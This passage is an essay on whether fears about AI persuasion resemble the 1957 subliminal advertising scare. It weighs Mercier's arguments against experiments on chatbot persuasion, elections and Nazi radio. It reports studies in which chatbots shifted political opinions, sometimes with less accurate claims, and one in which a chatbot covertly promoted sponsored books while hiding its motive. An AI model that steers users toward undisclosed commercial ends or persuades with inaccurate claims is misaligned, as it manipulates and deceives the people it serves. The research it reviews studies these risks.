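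American Affairs' *The Return of the Hidden Persuaders* makes the comparison with Vicary directly. It cites an estimate that targeted advertisements are about twice as effective as untargeted ones, which is more generous than Törnberg's summary. Doubling a small effect still leaves it small, so if an ordinary advertisement persuaded one viewer in a thousand, a targeted one would persuade two. The article likens targeting to a salesperson telephoning someone who has already shown interest. The estimate came from researchers at Yahoo! and Facebook, which both sell targeted advertising and so have an interest in showing that it works. The article is less reliable on 1957 itself. It calls the cinema a "perfectly controlled environment" for Vicary's experiment, even though the experiment had no comparison group.

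Some sceptics rely on a longer list of false alarms. Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* compares the film to past panics about the bicycle, the waltz, chess and the telephone, and says almost none of them proved accurate. Such a list is a weak reason for caution about new warnings, because people compile it by looking for panics, and warnings that turned out to be right aren't remembered as panics.

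### Mercier on why people are hard to persuade

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at France's national research centre, the CNRS, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is usually thought. In his Reason article *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he argues that the fear of flashed messages such as "drink Coke" and the fear of brainwashing both depend on the same old assumption, that people are easier to influence when they think less. A prisoner worn down by interrogators and a filmgoer who never notices the slogan are both supposed to be defenceless because they cannot reflect.

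In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Mercier bases his reply on evolutionary biology. He argues that communication has to benefit both the sender and the receiver on average. If listening did more harm than good, receivers would evolve to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal and the gazelle benefits from sending it. A foetus, by contrast, has no honest way to show its mother how much food it needs. It releases large amounts of hormones to get more, the mother produces her own to resist, and neither gains anything.

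Humans depend on communication far more than other apes do, so Mercier concludes that they must have good ways of checking it. He calls these checks open vigilance. People can be open to useful information because they are vigilant about who is offering it and whether it makes sense. Mercier thinks our ancestors probably started out suspicious and became more open as their checks improved. He compares them to chimpanzees, which generally ignore a human who tries to help them by pointing. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly learned to doubt.

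This means that bypassing people's conscious thought should not make them easy to persuade. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* quotes the book's claim that people "veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas" by default, and that it takes trust, demonstrated expertise or sound arguments to change their minds. A slogan flashed too briefly to notice offers none of these. Applying Mercier's general theory to Vicary's flashes is an inference, but the theory fits the Lipton Ice experiments reasonably well, since the brand name seemed to affect mainly people who already wanted a drink.

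Mercier also points out that mass persuasion usually achieves little. He told Freethink about a study in which doubling a company's television advertising budget raised sales by about 1%. Simon and Altay cite a larger estimate from a review of several hundred results, in which spending 1% more on advertising raised sales by 0.12% on average. At that rate, doubling the spending would raise sales by about 9%. Both figures are far below the rise in popcorn sales that Vicary claimed.

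Another of his examples is less convincing. He says that 80% of French people were hesitant about Covid vaccines at first, and that 80% came to support them after seeing for themselves that the vaccines worked. But in 2021 France also introduced a health pass that made life awkward for unvaccinated people, so experience was not the only thing that changed.

One objection is that human minds evolved in small groups and now face professional persuaders with research budgets. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to diet, where instincts that once served people well are poorly suited to foods such as Doritos. Mercier accepted that the modern environment causes mistakes, but said that the more common mistake is to reject accurate information. Nearly everyone who believes an election was stolen, for example, has heard the correct account and dismissed it.

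Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that writers have greatly exaggerated people's gullibility, but is not persuaded that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful. Mercier's own experience gives the reviewer some support, since he once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor in need of a taxi. Americans reported losing $10 billion to scams in 2023. A method can fail on almost everyone and still badly harm the few it works on, and averages from advertising studies would not show this.

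### Predictions about AI and the elections of 2024

Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that Mercier thinks most stories about AI making misinformation radically worse are "nonsense". Mercier had already given his reasons in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), written within a year of ChatGPT's release. The paper answers fears that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

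On quantity, the paper argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user saw few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions did most of the reading. On quality, it noted that forgers had had Photoshop for decades, and that AI could improve honest journalism too. Because people see so much more reliable news than false news, AI would have to increase the appeal of false news 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before the gains to false news outweighed the gains to reliable news.

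The argument about personalisation depended most on conditions at the time. The paper said that language models had no direct information about their users, and that the main cost was reaching people, not writing the message. A footnote mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as "entirely speculative at the moment". By 2025, relationships between people and AI had become one of the six main concerns that Simon and Altay examined. The 2023 paper also acknowledged that most of its evidence came from wealthy democracies.

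In a 2025 review, Simon and Altay compared predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They found that the large effects had not appeared, and that familiar causes, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered more.

It supports this with research on campaigns in general. One analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine further experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million voters had only small effects on turnout. Another experiment removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. It found no effect on how they felt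 about the candidates, whether they voted or how much they knew about politics. Opposing advertisements may partly have cancelled each other out there, at least in their effect on how people felt about the candidates.

The review makes a strong case that AI did not transform the 2024 elections. It can't rule out a shift of about a percentage point in a close race, which would be very hard to detect from results alone. Experiments on leaflets and television ads also don't measure how a ten-minute argument with a chatbot affects a voter. Simon and Altay treat decades of weak campaign effects as a reason to expect weak effects from AI, a reasonable starting assumption that needs testing.

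### How the two arguments differ

Simon and Altay use both lines of argument. They attribute the alarm over AI partly to the "third-person effect", people's tendency to think that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves, and partly to self-serving claims from industry, academics and experts. The second explanation is close to Vinsel's, but Vinsel's argument and Mercier's support different conclusions.

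Vinsel's argument is about who is making a claim and what they stand to gain. It is a good reason to give little weight to Altman's forecast as evidence, because Altman runs a company that benefits when people think its products are powerful. But it can't show that the forecast is wrong, since sellers are sometimes right about what they sell. Sceptics also have something to gain, because they have books to sell. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion in its safety framework counts slightly against the argument, since one would expect a company with this motive to keep advertising such a power.

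Mercier's argument is about how minds work, so it applies equally to forecasts of AI persuasion from people with nothing to gain. This makes it more ambitious than Vinsel's and easier to refute. If independent researchers found that AI systems could reliably change large numbers of people's minds with weak arguments and no basis for trust, that would be strong evidence against Mercier's argument. Vinsel could accept the result and still say that companies and critics had exaggerated before anyone had checked.

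Mercier's theory does, however, predict that strong arguments will work. He told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which people confidently gave the wrong answer to a logic or mathematics puzzle, then changed their minds quite easily when someone showed them a good argument. People can also argue back with a chatbot, and Mercier thinks they resist mass media partly because it doesn't let them do so.

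## Is AI persuasion like subliminal advertising?

If Mercier is right, a chatbot with good arguments should be fairly persuasive. Researchers have tested this far more thoroughly than anyone tested flashed messages. Vicary announced two percentages and withheld the details. In the largest study of AI persuasion, researchers registered their experiments in advance, randomly assigned 76,977 people to different conditions, and released their code.

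The team also had no chatbot to sell. Its members worked at universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This partly answers Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype, although people who study a danger also benefit if it turns out to be large.

### What the experiments found

For that study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The model argued for a set position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the conditions tested, the persuasive conversations moved people 9.4 points on average, compared with the control group. Conversations with one version of GPT-4o,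 then OpenAI's main model, moved them 11.8 points. Because these are points on a scale of agreement, a ten-point effect could come from everyone agreeing slightly more with the statement. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

The team also estimated that combining all the methods that helped would produce an effect of 15.9 points overall, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

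Most of the persuasion came from facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were often the least truthful. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive, so lying does not seem to explain GPT-4o's success. The errors may simply come from producing so many claims.

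In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about ten points. Americans probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles had about their candidates.

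*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate. The persuasion was not concealed, since participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

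In 2025 a group at Yale found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Three of its members, Chen, Kalla and Le, repeated the comparison with later models and 19,145 participants, and this time the chatbots were more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a conversation raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because the video failed to play and the researchers used a figure from their earlier study instead.

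Chatbots have also out-persuaded human experts. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than that. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it.

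The same study has the longest follow-up so far. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of a single conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### An argument in plain view

These results depend on a different mechanism from Vicary's. A chatbot gives reasons and answers objections, while a flash of "eat popcorn" gives the viewer nothing to consider. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack made this distinction in *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (Replication Index, August 2026), replying to an ethics paper that warned AI negotiators could exploit people's unconscious responses.

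Schimmack objects that the paper relied on the discredited research on old-age priming, and that the measured effect of subliminal advertising on choice is tiny. He also asks why an AI negotiator would need subliminal methods. A customer can hear that Apple is cool, know that this is advertising, and still pay more for an Apple product. An AI could likewise flatter people, create urgency, or choose the arguments most likely to appeal to them, in messages they can read. He concludes that open, personalised persuasion is a more plausible danger than subliminal influence, and that the paper drew attention to the wrong danger.

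If Schimmack is right, we can learn little about AI persuasion from the failure of subliminal advertising. Users can consciously perceive almost everything a chatbot does, and nobody concluded from Vicary's failure that salespeople or television commercials were harmless.

The experiments support him on openness but much less on personalisation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about the person made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. But the models in Hackenburg's larger study had fairly little information to work with. They were given the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions facts such as age and party. Neither study tested an assistant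 that someone has confided in for a year, which would have far more information about them.

Messages in plain view also let people use what Mercier calls open vigilance, though they seem to use it unevenly. They do take account of the source. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning reduced the AI's effect by about 46% in two American trials with 1,992 and 1,216 participants.

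People were much worse at judging the claims themselves. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt they had been lied to (*r* = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These results are a problem for Mercier's theory that people check whether a message makes sense, but they don't refute it. A false statistic can make sense to someone who can't look it up, and the theory doesn't imply that people can detect every plausible falsehood. The results do mean that people's resistance depends heavily on knowing when to distrust the speaker.

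### Books, petitions and donations

Vicary claimed to have increased sales, whereas most AI experiments measure opinions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes the closest modern equivalent to his popcorn test. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

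That is a gap of 38.8 percentage points, compared with about six in the more favourable version of Trappey's pooled result for subliminal advertising. When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, it made little difference (26.8%), so the sales talk mattered.

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, this fell to 14.6%, and 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book. Of all the AI experiments, this one comes nearest to the old fear of hidden persuasion, except that people had read every word and missed only the motive. Telling them the motive didn't help much. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without them. The political warnings worked better, perhaps because people have more reason to resist a political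 argument than a book recommendation.

Participants could also exchange their book for one dollar, and between 61% and 70% in each group did, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest, since people kept their sponsored books as often as others kept theirs. But most people may not have cared much which book they got, which would have made them easy to steer. Either way, the chatbot changed which book people picked without making them keener to have one, whereas Vicary claimed to have done something harder, which was to make an audience buy more popcorn.

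Political behaviour is harder to measure, because researchers can't watch people vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured petition signing instead. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

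Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. In the second experiment, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Sceptics are therefore right that changing people's opinions does not simply lead to a matching change in their behaviour, but this does not show that behaviour is harder to change.

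In one part of the debating study, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a typed conversation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation on another subject. The typed format probably favoured the AI, since fundraisers learn to raise money by talking to people. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

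### The problem of getting an audience

Vicary's audience could not avoid a flash that was over in an instant, whereas a chatbot can only persuade someone who is willing to type to it for several minutes. Participants in the chatbot experiments were willing because they were paid, which is the sceptics' best objection to applying the results to an election.

A Yale group (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports that the advertisement reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them (0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot.

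An invented example shows what this does to a large effect. Suppose that 2% of a population has a conversation with a chatbot, and that each of those people moves ten points towards a policy. The average for the whole population moves by

0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points.

If only 40% of that remains a month later, the shift is 0.08 points. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise it to 0.16 points. Getting 30% of the population to have the conversation would instead raise it to 1.2 points, so audience size matters more than any likely improvement in the arguments.

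Chatbots may still be worth the money to a campaign, but that depends on how well they and advertisements work outside surveys. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertisements. They assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in a survey, but that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost for advertisements to about $7. Advertisements would then be much cheaper than chatbots, even allowing for the later finding that newer chatbots beat advertisements in surveys.

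Sceptics can add that rival campaigns will use the same tools. If each side reaches similar people with equally good chatbots, the average effects should roughly cancel out, as they may with ordinary campaign advertising. This argument is weaker if the company that supplies the chatbots favours one side. The debating study points out that such a company could decide which positions its models argue for, and equal access would not protect against that.

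The objection about audiences is also weaker than it was in 2023, when Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that the main cost was reaching people. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and nobody has to pay them to do it. A campaign that builds its own chatbot still has to find an audience, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has one, as does anyone who can influence what that chatbot says. It is hard to tell from experiments with a single conversation how far such a company could shift opinion. Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading, or people might notice the slant and stop trusting the product.

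### Choosing a precedent

Vicary's story also cannot show how often fears about persuasion are false, because writers remember it precisely because his claim turned out to be worthless. Techdirt's list of panics has the same problem. To find out how often such fears are false, someone would have to list the methods of persuasion that caused alarm in some period, without looking at what happened next, and then check each one.

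Radio in Germany, by contrast, appears to have changed how people voted. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals as the content of the broadcasts changed. From 1929 the government broadcast pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took control of the stations. Five weeks later the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio.

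So radio lowered the Nazis' vote share by about four percentage points when their opponents controlled it and raised it by about three when the Nazis did. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. At least one historian has complained that later scholars believed his boasts, and Vinsel makes much the same complaint about critics of technology. If these estimates are right, Goebbels did exaggerate. But a danger can be real even when people exaggerate it, and radio still supplied about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933.

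The study also covered the period after the Nazis had consolidated power. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, exposure to Nazi radio increased deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours, and letters to an anti-Semitic newspaper. It reduced both in places without that history. Mercier reads this as support for his view that propaganda mostly works on people already inclined to agree, and can backfire on others.

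The petition results from the AI experiments fit that reading, since the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, but the opinion results do not. In the debating study, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. A broadcaster cannot answer a listener's objections, which may be why a broadcast can backfire where a conversation doesn't. Even if Mercier is right about radio, his reading is not very reassuring, because many Germans were already inclined to agree and encouraging them was enough to do terrible harm.

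Radio is no more representative than Vicary, because it is a famous case of propaganda that had consequences. Neither example can show how often such fears come true.

Some historians draw a different connection between the 1950s and the present. Rebecca Lemov describes what survives of Cold War mind control, and Charlie Williams, Sarah Marks and Daniel Pick see continuity between the persuasion research of the 1950s and today's targeted media. On this view, Vicary's flashes were one failed product of a much larger effort to study and influence people that continued without them. This continuity is a good reason to look beyond 1957, but it isn't evidence that the later methods work, since people can pursue the same ambition for seventy years without achieving it.
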